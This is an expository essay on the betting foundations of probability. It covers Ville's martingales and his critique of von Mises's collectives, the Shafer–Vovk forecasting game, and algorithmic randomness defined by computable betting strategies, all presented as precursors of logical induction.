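# Betting foundations of probability and forecasting as precursors of logical induction

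## Forecasts as prices that a gambler may bet against

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising those probabilities as new theorems are proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and described it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their test for a good set of probabilities treats each one as a price at which anyone may trade. The probabilities pass if no trader who computes efficiently could make unlimited profits at limited risk.

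Judging probabilities by how gamblers fare against them is a much older method than logical induction. The French mathematician Jean Ville used this method in the 1930s to improve an earlier definition of a random sequence. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra later showed how a forecaster can stay calibrated (it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain) without knowing anything about what causes the weather. Then, in 2001, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt a good part of probability theory on betting. These constructions closely resemble logical induction, but whether the mathematics is the same and whether they influenced logical induction are separate questions that depend on different evidence.

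### A probability as the price of a ticket

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If a forecast is treated as a price, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 is willing to buy or sell these tickets at 70 cents. A gambler who thinks rain is more likely than that will buy, while one who thinks it is less likely will sell, taking 70 cents now and owing $1 if it rains. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, treats selling tickets as buying a negative number of them, so a single number gives both the direction and the size of a bet.

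Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used prices of this kind to defend the ordinary laws of probability. A forecaster whose prices break those laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. If the forecaster will pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain, anyone can sell the forecaster both, collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1.

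A Dutch book exposes prices that conflict with one another. But a forecaster can keep every price consistent and still be badly wrong day after day, and a gambler can expose this error only by betting over time.

### The forecasting game

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, set up a game with three players, whom they call Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. Skeptic starts with capital K_0 = 1. On round n, Forecaster announces a price p_n between 0 and 1. Skeptic sees the price and chooses a number of tickets s_n, which may be any real number, negative for a sale. Reality then announces y_n, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and Skeptic's capital becomes

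K_n = K_(n-1) + s_n(y_n - p_n).

Each ticket costs p_n and pays y_n, so the bracket is the net gain per ticket. All three players see every move. In the fuller version, Reality also begins each round by announcing some side information, such as a weather map, which the other two players may use.

Skeptic must choose his stakes so that his capital cannot fall below zero, whatever the other players do. With capital K and a price of p, he can buy at most K/p tickets or sell at most K/(1-p).

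Here are three rounds of play, with rain as the event.

| Round | Price p_n | Tickets s_n | Outcome y_n | Gain s_n(y_n - p_n) | Capital K_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | -2 | 0 | +1.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | -0.8 | 2.1 |

In round 2, Skeptic thinks the price of 0.7 is too high and sells two tickets for $1.40. The day stays dry and he keeps the money. Rain would have cost him 60 cents net and left him with 90 cents, so the rules allowed the sale. In round 3, he thinks the price of 0.2 is too low, buys four tickets for 80 cents and loses the 80 cents.

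Vovk and colleagues read K_n as a measure of how badly Forecaster has done so far. If the outcomes really do follow the announced probabilities, the chance that Skeptic's capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C, whatever rule he bets by. This bound is one half of the equivalence Ville proved between getting rich and witnessing an improbable event. Skeptic's peak of 2.9 is therefore weak evidence against Forecaster, because the chance of reaching it could be as high as about one in three even if the forecasts were faultless. A capital of 1,000 would be strong evidence. Shafer accordingly explains confidence in Forecaster as the expectation that nobody will multiply their money by a large factor without risking bankruptcy.

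### Martingales, and why losses need a floor

Suppose someone writes down what Skeptic's capital would be after every possible run of outcomes. The result is a function m on strings of 0s and 1s. For a fair coin, with every price at 0.5, Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, give the condition that such a function has to meet:

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1))/2,

where x0 and x1 are the string x with one more outcome added. A function with this property is a martingale. At other prices the average is a weighted one, with weight p on the capital after a 1 and weight 1-p on the capital after a 0. Round 2 above is an example. Skeptic enters with 1.5 and leaves with either 0.9 (weight 0.7) or 2.9 (weight 0.3), and 0.63 + 0.87 is 1.5 again. By choosing his stakes he can move money from some futures to others, but he cannot raise the average.

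A supermartingale allows the gambler to waste money. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (Muchnik, 2008) describes a version in which he bets part of his money on 0 and part on 1 and throws away the rest. The stake on the correct outcome doubles and the other is lost. A gambler who starts with 1 and bets 0.4 on 0 and 0.5 on 1 ends the round with 0.8 or 1.0. The average is 0.9, which is less than the 1 he started with, so the equality above weakens to "greater than or equal to". Throwing money away doesn't help the gambler, but the looser definition is useful when a computer can only approximate a betting strategy from below.

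Conversely, every test supermartingale, meaning a nonnegative one that starts at 1, is the wealth of some bettor who accepts only fair bets, as *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proves. The bet on each round is the ratio of the new value to the old. Supermartingales can also be defined without a probability distribution. In *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025), a process is a supermartingale if its present value is at least the smallest sum a bettor would need to secure its next value with the available bets, whatever the outcome.

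*Ville's Martingales (2 fragments)* (1998) points out that Ville used the word "martingale" both for a system of betting and for the random course of the gambler's fortune. He took the word from the casino, where it had the narrower meaning of doubling the stake after each loss. Mansuy (2009), in *The Origins of the Word “Martingale”*, finds that meaning in a French dictionary of 1750, in an entry about the card game faro. According to the entry, a player who does this is sure to leave with a profit, "provided that he wins once".

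A player who starts with a stake of 1 and doubles it after each loss has lost 1,023 after ten straight losses. He stakes 1,024 on the eleventh bet, and a win puts him ahead by 1. With a fair coin, a win eventually comes with probability one, so a player with unlimited credit eventually makes his profit and can repeat the strategy as often as he likes. With such credit, Skeptic could grow as rich as he pleased against a Forecaster who announced 0.5 for a fair coin, so his capital would not be evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

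The floor at zero removes this. A player who starts with 1,023 can afford ten bets. He ends with 1,024 unless he loses all ten, which happens with probability 1/1,024 and leaves him with nothing. He therefore multiplies his money by 1,024/1,023 with probability 1,023/1,024, the highest probability the 1/C bound allows. Ville's own conditions include the floor, since the gambler starts with one unit and on each trial stakes no more than he currently has (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*). The limit on risk in logical induction serves the same purpose.

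### Prices that leave a bettor nothing to gain

So far, Skeptic has responded to prices that were already set. Several later constructions instead start from a rule that fixes how much Skeptic would stake at each possible price, then look for a price that makes the rule harmless. Two theorems supply such prices.

A continuous function of one variable is one whose graph has no jumps. If such a function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it equals zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem. Suppose Skeptic's rule is to take 3 - 5p tickets at price p. He buys three at a price of 0, sells two at a price of 1, and does neither at 0.6. A Forecaster who announces 0.6 therefore loses nothing to him that day, whether or not it rains.

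When many tickets are on offer at once, Forecaster must set a price for each, and a bettor's stake on one ticket may depend on the price of another. Two prices between 0 and 1 correspond to a point in a square, and three to a point in a cube. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous rule that takes each point of such a region to a point of the same region leaves at least one point where it is. This holds in any finite number of dimensions. The usual illustration is a gently stirred cup of coffee, in which some drop ends up exactly where it began.

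Suppose the rule raises the price of each ticket the bettor buys and lowers the price of each ticket he sells, while keeping every price in the range from 0 to 1. If this rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each ticket the bettor either makes no trade, buys at 1, or sells at 0. None of these can earn him anything.

The theorem guarantees that such a list exists, but it gives no method for finding one, and there may be several. Both theorems require continuity. A rule that moves every price below 0.5 to 1, and every other price to 0, leaves no price unchanged. Likewise, a bettor who buys one ticket when the price is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or above never stakes zero. Much of what follows depends on whether a theory admits bettors who can switch this abruptly.

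### Not knowing the world and not having done the sum

Thinking alone can't settle whether it will rain. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this kind of uncertainty with another. A computer's program may be known while its output is not. The output might depend on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, a calculation nobody has run. In the second case, thinking can settle the question without any new observation. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what a known computation will output, or more generally about what follows from things already known.

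Ordinary probability theory does not allow a forecaster to be uncertain about a digit of π. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the forecaster must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applied to its denial forces the probability of B down to 0. Before doing the calculation, a sensible person would offer 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if B is true, but that price breaks the law in either case.

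The Dutch book argument leads to the same conclusion. Someone who has worked out the digit can trade against a price of 10 cents and be sure of a profit, because the digit could not have been different. To be safe from every such bettor, the forecaster must be logically omniscient, already aware of all the consequences of what he knows. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, regard that demand as implausibly strong. The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950. One possible fix, which Ian Hacking explored in 1967, is to enforce the law only once someone has proved that A implies B, but this doesn't settle what the prices should be before the proof. Logical induction keeps the betting test but allows only betting strategies that a computer can produce efficiently. Ten cents can then be a good price for a ticket on a remote digit of π, as long as no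 efficient method predicts such digits better.

### Two questions to put to each construction

A theory of this kind must first specify which bettors the forecasts have to withstand. It can't require them to withstand every bettor, because for any sequence of outcomes there is a strategy that bets correctly every time. At prices of 0.5, with everything staked on each round, that strategy turns 1 into 1,024 in ten rounds. It exists mathematically even if nobody knows the outcomes in advance, and only a forecaster who was certain and right on every round could prevent it from gaining. Each theory therefore restricts the strategies it considers. Ville used a countable family, later writers used strategies that a computer can carry out, and others used those whose stakes vary continuously with the price. This choice largely determines what counts as a good forecast, since poor forecasts pass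 if the class of strategies is too narrow and none pass if it is too wide.

Whether anyone can produce such forecasts whatever happens is a separate question. The 1/C bound assumes that the outcomes follow the announced probabilities, and a forecaster who does not know how the outcomes arise cannot justify that assumption. The two games in Vovk and colleagues' *Defensive Forecasting* differ on this point. In the game for testing forecasts, Skeptic plays against Forecaster and Reality as a team, while in the game for constructing them, Forecaster plays alone against Skeptic and Reality. Reality still moves last, after Forecaster announces the price.

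## Ville's martingales and his objection to collectives

Mathematicians first took up the question of which bettors to admit in a dispute about random sequences. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, which he called collectives, just as geometry studies lines and planes. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he wrote that the theory's only aim was to describe repeatable events such as games of chance.

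For coin tosses recorded as 1s and 0s, a collective has to meet two conditions:

- The fraction of 1s among the first n terms approaches a limit p as n grows.
- Every infinite subsequence that an admissible place selection picks out has the same limit p.

A place selection is a rule for choosing terms from a sequence, where the choice of each term depends only on the terms before it. The rule can be to take every term whose position is a prime number, or every term that follows a 1, but it cannot be to take every 1. The philosopher Broad (1937) wrote that whether an item is selected must be independent of the "particular alternative which it manifests".

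The second condition rules out sequences such as 10101010... The limiting frequency of 1s in this sequence is 1/2, but the terms in odd positions are all 1s, so a gambler who bets on 1 at only those positions wins every time. Von Mises called the condition the principle of the excluded gambling system. His evidence that collectives exist was the long record of failed systems for beating the casino.

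On this view, a probability calculation derives the limiting frequency in one collective from that in another. For example, suppose 1s have limiting frequency p in a collective of 0s and 1s. If we divide the collective into successive groups of three and replace each group with its majority value, the limiting frequency of 1s in the new sequence is 3p² - 2p³, so 0.6 becomes 0.648.

### Which place selections to admit

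Von Mises did not at first say exactly what counts as a place selection. If every rule that ignores the current term counts, there are no collectives except trivial ones with limit 0 or 1. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014) credits the following argument for this to Erich Kamke. Any set of positions defines a place selection, for example "take terms 2, 3, 7 and so on", which doesn't depend on any outcomes. For any sequence, one such set contains exactly the positions of the 1s, so the corresponding selection picks only 1s. If all place selections are admissible, this one is too, even if nobody knows the set in advance.

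Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested admitting only selection rules that pick a term when the few terms just before it match a fixed pattern. A simple algorithm can generate sequences that keep the same limiting frequencies under all such rules. Von Mises rejected the idea because he did not regard such predictable sequences as random.

Abraham Wald proposed a restriction that von Mises accepted: one may use any family of place selections, provided it is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He presented it in February 1935 at Karl Menger's mathematical seminar in Vienna, in response to a talk by Popper. A formal system of arithmetic has only countably many formulas, so it can define only countably many selections, and any real application needs only a few. Wald proved that for every such family and every p strictly between 0 and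 1 there are as many collectives as there are real numbers.

The modern proof uses the law of large numbers. If a place selection picks terms from independent tosses with probability p, the terms it picks are also independent tosses with probability p. The probability that their frequency fails to approach p is therefore zero. The union of countably many events of probability zero also has probability zero, so for almost every sequence, the frequency approaches p under every selection in the family.

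In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the place selections that a computer can carry out. There are countably many of these, so Wald's theorem applies and collectives exist. But no program can generate a collective whose limiting frequency of 1s is strictly between 0 and 1. If one could, a place selection could run the same program to compute each term in advance and select only the 1s.

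### A sequence that passes every selection on the list

After Wald showed that von Mises's conditions are not too strong, Ville, who attended the same seminar, argued that they are too weak. He had trained in Paris, where many probabilists held that probability theory makes predictions about the world only when it gives an event a probability near or equal to one. The law of large numbers is one such prediction, but there are others.

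One of these is the law of the iterated logarithm. Let S_n be the number of 1s minus the number of 0s after n tosses of a fair coin. With probability one, S_n keeps crossing zero, and on each side its distance from zero comes close to √(2n ln ln n) infinitely often. For a million tosses, that distance is about 2,290.

Ville announced his result in 1936 and published the proof in his 1939 thesis. For any countable family of place selections, there is a sequence in which the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that the family picks out, yet S_n never falls below zero, so the running frequency never drops below 1/2. (Ville put the 0s in the lead, which makes no difference.) For a fair coin, the probability that the 1s never fall behind is about 8 per cent over 100 tosses and 0.8 per cent over 10,000, and it approaches zero as the number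 of tosses grows. The sequence thus violates the law of the iterated logarithm even though it passes every selection in the family. Adding more selections does not help, because the theorem applies to the larger family too.

Wald's method of building a collective produces such a sequence for a finite list of selections. Before writing each term, he checks which selections on the list would pick it. Terms picked by exactly the same selections form a group, and the terms within each group alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

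Suppose the list has two selections. Selection A picks every term that follows a 1, and selection B picks every term that follows two 1s in a row.

| Term | Picked by | Earlier terms in the group | Value | S_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | A and B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | neither | 2 | 1 | 2 |
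| 7 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | neither | 3 | 0 | 0 |

From here the pattern 11100100 repeats forever. In each block of eight, A selects 1, 1, 0, 0 and B selects 1, 0, so the frequency of 1s in both selections is 1/2. At any point, each group contains either equal numbers of 1s and 0s or one extra 1, so S_n is never negative and never exceeds the number of groups, which is at most 2^k for a list of k selections.

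*Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, by Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, explains why an infinite list of selections needs more care. If the groups depended on the entire list, every term might start a new group, and the sequence would be all 1s. Adding the selections one at a time can also fail. A selection might pick terms only rarely, and each time a newly added selection might pick the same term, so that almost all of the first selection's terms start new groups and are 1s.

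Lieb and colleagues solve this by forming the groups from only the first i selections and raising i slowly. Each selection must pick more than 3^i terms at cut-off i before any of its terms use cut-off i + 1. The first i selections define at most 2^i groups, and each group leaves at most one 1 without a matching 0. A surplus of 1s of the order of 2^i is therefore spread over at least 3^i terms, so its share shrinks to zero. Replacing 3 with a larger number keeps the surplus below any chosen power of n, up to a constant factor. A real coin's swings are much larger, at least of the order of √n.

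### How a gambler makes money from the fault

Bienvenu and Shen restate von Mises's test as a game, which makes it easier to compare with Ville's. In von Mises's version, a player stakes $1 at a time on whichever terms of the sequence she chooses and may run up any debt. She wins only if her average gain per bet does not shrink to zero, so a profit that grows without limit but more slowly than the number of bets does not count. In Ville's version, the player starts with a fixed sum and can never go into debt. She wins if her capital grows without bound, however slowly.

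The simplest gambler to try against Ville's sequence starts with 1, stakes one unit on "one" in every round at even odds, and stops if he goes broke. This is the same as buying two tickets at 50 cents each in every round. Until he stops, his capital after n rounds is 1 + S_n. Over the eight terms above, his capital is 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1. S_n never falls below zero, so he never goes broke, and if S_n grows without bound, so does his capital.

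In this example S_n stays between 0 and 3, so he never has more than 4. But a different gambler can profit from the bounded case. Whenever S_n is 0, the next term must be a 1, because a 0 would put the 0s in the lead. This gambler stakes everything, but only at those moments, so he bets on terms 1, 9, 17 and so on. He wins every bet and has 1,024 after 80 terms.

More generally, if S_n stays bounded, it returns infinitely often to some lowest level d, and after some time T it never goes below d. A gambler who knew d and T could stake everything each time S_n returned to d. He doesn't know them, but there are only countably many possible pairs, so he can divide his money among them. He gives half to the fixed-stake strategy and 2^-(d+T+3) to each pair, for d and T = 0, 1, 2, and so on, which makes the shares add up to 1. The share on the right pair doubles again and again, and each wrong pair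 can lose only its own share. Together, these strategies form a single martingale that grows without bound on every sequence in which the 1s never fall behind.

A place selection can copy part of this. The rule "take the next term whenever S_n = d and n is at least T" is one, and with the right d and T it would pick only 1s. A family containing all selections of this kind excludes every sequence with bounded S_n in which the 1s never fall behind. But Ville's theorem still provides a sequence that passes the enlarged family, and in that sequence S_n must tend to infinity, though more slowly than n. The fixed-stake gambler becomes infinitely rich on it, while every subsequence picked by the family still has a limiting frequency of 1/2. This is possible because the limiting frequency depends on profit as a fraction of the number of bets, and that fraction tends to zero when profit accumulates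 this slowly.

### Ville's inequality

The 1/C bound on a gambler's chance of ever reaching C is Ville's inequality. It holds for every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 and every C above 1, provided the outcomes follow the stated probabilities.

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as his capital reaches C. Betting nothing leaves his capital unchanged, so his capital is still a martingale and its average value after N rounds is still 1. He finishes those rounds with at least C if his capital reached C, and with at least 0 otherwise. The average is therefore at least C × P_N, where P_N is the probability of reaching C within N rounds. Since the average is 1, P_N is at most 1/C. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching C.

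The same proof works for a supermartingale, whose average is at most 1. The inequality also covers the whole history of play at once, so it still holds if an observer stops the game at any moment, even because the gambler is ahead. Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, traces the result to page 100 of Ville's book and adds that modern textbooks often list it among Doob's inequalities.

### Why betting can replace any other test

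Ville also proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some nonnegative martingale is unbounded on every sequence in the event. One direction follows from Ville's inequality. If a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 is unbounded on every sequence in the event, it reaches every level C there, so the event has probability at most 1/C for every C and therefore probability zero.

The other half requires a way to turn an unlikely event into a betting strategy. Suppose first that the event depends on only N tosses and has probability ε. After each toss, let the gambler hold

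m(x) = (probability of the event given the outcomes x so far) / ε.

He starts with ε/ε = 1. The current probability of the event is always the average of its two possible values after the next toss, so m is a martingale. He ends with 1/ε if the event happens and with nothing otherwise.

The event of getting at least two heads in three tosses has probability 1/2. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes 0.50 on heads in the first toss, which leaves him with 1.50 if he wins or 0.50 if he loses. Either way, he stakes another 0.50 on heads in the second toss. If both tosses are heads, he has 2 and stops. If both are tails, he has nothing. If there is one of each, he has 1, which he stakes on heads in the third toss. He ends with 2 exactly when there are at least two heads.

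For an event E of probability zero that depends on infinitely many tosses, the proof of Ville's result uses infinitely many such gamblers, one for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because E has probability zero, for each k there is an event U_k that contains E, has probability at most 2^-k and, if it happens, is certain after finitely many tosses. Gambler k's capital always equals the probability of U_k given the tosses so far. Together the gamblers start with at most 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. If E happens, so does every U_k, so each gambler's capital eventually reaches 1 and their combined capital grows without bound.

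These results let Vovk and colleagues compare betting with the usual way of testing a probability distribution, in which a statistician names an unlikely event in advance and rejects the distribution if the event happens. Betting is a valid test because a gambler who starts with 1 reaches C with probability at most 1/C, so rejecting the distribution when he reaches a large C also relies on an unlikely event. Betting is also universal, because for any event with probability below ε, some strategy turns 1 into more than 1/ε whenever the event happens. A test that rejects on an event of probability below 5 per cent therefore has a matching strategy that multiplies the gambler's money by more than 20 when the event happens. For 1 per cent, the factor is more than 100.

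Place selections are valid in the same sense, but Ville's sequence shows that they are not universal. Vovk and colleagues consider universality the most important advantage of betting over von Mises's approach.

Despite this universality, no single strategy detects everything, because any given martingale stays bounded on almost every sequence. The strategy that makes unbounded gains depends on the sequence. A gambler can combine countably many strategies, as above, but someone still has to choose them, just as Wald had to choose a family of place selections.

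The construction also needs a probability for every possible course of the game, because the gambler must know how likely the event is at each stage. A weather forecaster who announces one price a day may have no such distribution. Vovk extended the equivalence to this case using an upper probability defined from the prices alone.

### How probabilists received the work

William Feller reviewed Ville's 1936 note in two sentences and could not see why anyone would want such a result. At a conference in Geneva the next year, Maurice Fréchet presented Ville's result as part of a broad attack on collectives. Wald replied that critics had first complained that the theory excluded too many sequences and were now complaining that it excluded too few. He also doubted that every prediction of probability one mattered as much as the convergence of frequencies. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but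 saw no reason to change his own theory, and admitted that he did not understand Ville's alternative.

Wald's reply is reasonable if a collective only has to explain what a probability is, because Ville's sequence does have stable frequencies. It is much weaker if a collective has to be a plausible record of fair coin tosses, and von Mises had used the behaviour of real games to argue for his second condition. Bienvenu and colleagues report that Ville extended this argument, saying that if the principle of the excluded gambling system rules out winning by choosing when to bet, it should also rule out winning by choosing how much to bet.

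Wald proposed repairing von Mises's theory by adding special place selections. The sequences from which such a selection picks infinitely many terms have probability zero, and Wald would exclude them. Fréchet admired the idea but thought it sacrificed the simplicity of von Mises's theory, and nobody seems to have pursued it. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that it is close to Ville's own approach, since one such selection could take the next term each time a gambler's capital reaches a new high.

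Under French practice, Ville could not publish his proofs until the university accepted his thesis, which Fréchet delayed by asking for more analysis. Ville defended the thesis in March 1939, and Émile Borel published it as a book that circulated widely but apparently had few readers. Church's paper on computable place selections did not mention it. As late as 1964, the probabilist Paul Lévy told Fréchet that he had never quite understood Ville's definition of a martingale.

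Joseph Doob did understand it. His review of the book for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* (Doob, 1939) was, according to Bienvenu and colleagues, one of only two to mention that martingales could replace place selections. He gave Ville full credit for inventing the concept and developed it within Andrei Kolmogorov's theory, which starts from a probability distribution. In that theory, a martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, equals the present one. Martingales became central to probability theory in this form, but mathematicians no longer needed a gambler to decide whether a sequence was random. Vovk and Shafer (2003) describe a martingale-based foundation for probability as an approach Kolmogorov did not consider. When Ville was a candidate for a chair in Paris in 1959, a colleague's report praised his thesis for helping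 to put the foundations of measure theory in order.

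## Random sequences defined by computable betting strategies

Computer programs form a countable family that nobody has to choose, which Wald and Ville lacked. Church had already used programs to limit place selections, and in 1966 Per Martin-Löf applied the same idea to events of probability zero. A few years later Claus-Peter Schnorr showed that Martin-Löf's random sequences are exactly those on which no gambler in a certain class can get rich.

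### Effective null sets

For a fair coin, a Martin-Löf test is a program that writes a separate, possibly infinite list of finite strings for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let U_k be the event that the sequence of tosses begins with some string on list k. The probability of U_k must be at most 2^-k. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every U_k, and the set of sequences that fail is an effective null set. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test.

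Suppose a sequence has a 1 in every even position. List k of a test can contain all strings of length 2k that have a 1 in every even position. Then U_k has probability 2^-k and the sequence belongs to every U_k, so the sequence fails the test. Every computable sequence also fails some test, because list k can contain just the string of its first k terms.

There are only countably many programs, so almost every sequence passes all the tests. A single universal test can also replace them all. It runs every program at once and adds to its own list k every string that program i puts on list k + i, so the probability of its U_k is at most 2^-(k+1) + 2^-(k+2) + ..., which is 2^-k. Some programs will break the limit on probability, and there is no way to tell in general which ones, so the universal test ignores any string that would take a list over its limit. A valid test never loses a string this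 way. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*, call a closely related device trimming.

### Schnorr's theorem

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising lower bounds that approach its value, though the program need not compute how close they are. Schnorr's theorem states that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower semicomputable supermartingale grows without bound on it. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) presents this as the third main approach to random sequences, based on unpredictability, alongside those based on statistical tests and incompressibility.

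To prove one direction, suppose that such a supermartingale starts with capital at most 1 and is unbounded on some sequence. Let U_k be the event that the capital ever exceeds 2^k. A program can list the strings on which this happens, because whenever the capital exceeds 2^k, one of its lower bounds eventually does too. By Ville's inequality, U_k has probability at most 2^-k. These events therefore form a Martin-Löf test, which the sequence fails.

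The proof of the other direction uses Ville's gamblers again, one for each k, whose capital is the probability of U_k given the tosses so far. Their combined capital grows without bound on any sequence that fails the test, so we need only check computability. Adding strings to list k can only raise the probability of U_k given any string of tosses, so the program can approximate each gambler's capital, and the total, from below.

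A gambler of this kind could not play in a real casino, because the correct stake may not be known before the toss. Suppose the program has so far put only the string 00 on list 1. The first gambler then seems to hold 1/4 before any toss, 1/2 if the first toss gives 0, and nothing if it gives 1, which amounts to a stake of 1/4 on 0. If the program later adds 11 to the list, possibly long after the toss, all three figures become 1/2, and the correct stake on the first toss is zero. In general, a stake depends on the difference between two capitals, and lower bounds on both don't give a bound on the difference.

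### Bettors who can work out their stakes

Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's notion of randomness was too strong and proposed two alternatives (*Subcomputable Schnorr Randomness*, 2016). In one of them, computable randomness, the gambler's martingale must be computable, so a program can calculate the capital after any string, and hence the stake, to any desired precision.

Schnorr randomness also depends on how fast the gambler's capital grows. A computable martingale wins in this sense only if the capital infinitely often exceeds some computable function that never decreases and has no upper bound. A gambler whose capital grows more slowly than every such function does not win, because no one could have promised the gains in advance. In terms of tests, Schnorr also requires that a program can compute the probability of each U_k. The gambler in the example would then know that list 1 has a total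 probability of 1/2, and would wait for the string 11 to appear before betting.

*Randomness and imprecision* (2023) proves that for every computable test supermartingale T there is another, R, whose values are positive rational numbers that a program can compute exactly. After n rounds, 4R differs from T by at most 4 × 2^-n. The gambler's capital under R is therefore about a quarter of the capital under T, and it grows without bound exactly when T does.

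A further restriction limits computing time. Schnorr considered such limits early on, and in the 1990s the American computer scientist Jack Lutz used martingales that run in polynomial time to measure the size of sets of computational problems. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a general version. A sequence is random for a time limit g if every martingale that a program can compute within a constant multiple of g(t) steps, given everything revealed by time t, stays bounded on it. The paper calls this bounded Schnorr randomness, but the definition sets no minimum rate for the martingale's growth, so it is closer to a time-limited form of computable randomness.

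| Kind of randomness | Bettors it has to withstand | What counts as winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin-Löf | Lower semicomputable supermartingales | Unbounded capital |
| Computable | Computable martingales | Unbounded capital |
| Schnorr | Computable martingales | Capital that exceeds a computable, unbounded function infinitely often |
| Polynomial-time | Martingales computable in polynomial time | Unbounded capital |

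Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is both Schnorr random and polynomial-time random. None of these implications holds in reverse. Schnorr randomness weakens computable randomness by setting a stricter standard for a betting strategy's success, while polynomial-time randomness weakens it by considering only strategies computable in polynomial time.

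### A sequence that beats slow gamblers and loses to a faster one

Three gamblers each start with $32 and bet half their capital in every round at even odds. A always bets on 1. B bets that the last outcome will repeat, and C bets that it will change, so neither bets in round 1. An opponent who knows their rules adds up their stakes before each round and picks the outcome that makes them lose money as a group.

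| Round | Net stake | Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| 1 | 16 on 1 | 0 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 on 1 | 0 | 8 | 48 | 16 | 72 |
| 3 | 12 on 0 | 1 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 on 1 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 54 |
| 5 | 15 on 1 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 39 |

One gambler may gain for a while, as B does in round 2, but the three gamblers' total never rises, so none of them can ever have more than $96. A fourth gambler also starts with $32, but works out the other three players' stakes and bets everything on the opponent's choice each round. After five rounds, this gambler has $1,024.

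The same method works against every gambler with a given time limit. Suppose each program may use at most n² steps to compute its stake in round n, and must stop betting for good if it runs over time or bets more than it has. Program i joins in round i with starting capital 2^-i, so the programs start with at most 1 in total. If each outcome is one on which the group as a whole doesn't gain, the total never exceeds 1. Program i can therefore multiply its capital by at most 2^i after it joins. Had it bet from the first round, it could have multiplied its capital by at most another 2^i before round i, so its capital stays bounded.

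The resulting sequence is random for gamblers limited to n² steps. It is also computable, because finding the nth term only requires running n programs for n² steps each and adding up their stakes. A gambler with a limit of n^10 steps has time to repeat this construction, and so can win every bet from some round onwards. If n² is replaced by a time limit that grows faster than any polynomial, the construction gives a computable sequence that is random for every polynomial-time gambler.

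No computable gambler is best. For any computable martingale with exact values, a program can choose each term of a sequence so that the martingale's capital never rises. The resulting sequence is computable, so another computable gambler can double his money on every term.

### The universal semimeasure

Lower semicomputable bettors do have a best member, up to a constant factor. To see why, it helps to treat a gambler's capital as a rival opinion about the coin. Let m(x) be the capital after a string x of n tosses, and let μ(x) = m(x) × 2^-n. The supermartingale condition then becomes

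μ(x) ≥ μ(x0) + μ(x1).

A nonnegative function μ with this property, whose value on the empty string is at most 1, is a semimeasure. It assigns weight to strings as a probability measure does, except that the weights on x0 and x1 may add up to less than the weight on x. If P is any other set of forecasts that gives every string positive probability, the gambler's capital after x is μ(x)/P(x). A gambler who has turned 1 into 1,000 has in effect assigned the observed outcomes 1,000 times the probability that the forecasts gave them.

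Semimeasures also arise from programs that take coin tosses as input and write 0s and 1s as output. If μ(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, the missing weight is the probability that the program writes x and then nothing more. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some program of this kind.

The universal semimeasure M is a mixture of all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (Canel, 2026) builds it by listing every program that tries to approximate a semimeasure this way, leaving out any increase that would break the inequality above, and adding up the results with weight 2^-i for the i-th. Probability measures can't be listed similarly, because a program may stop raising its lower bounds at any point, and nobody can tell in advance whether it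 will. Semimeasures avoid this problem because they allow some of the probability to be missing.

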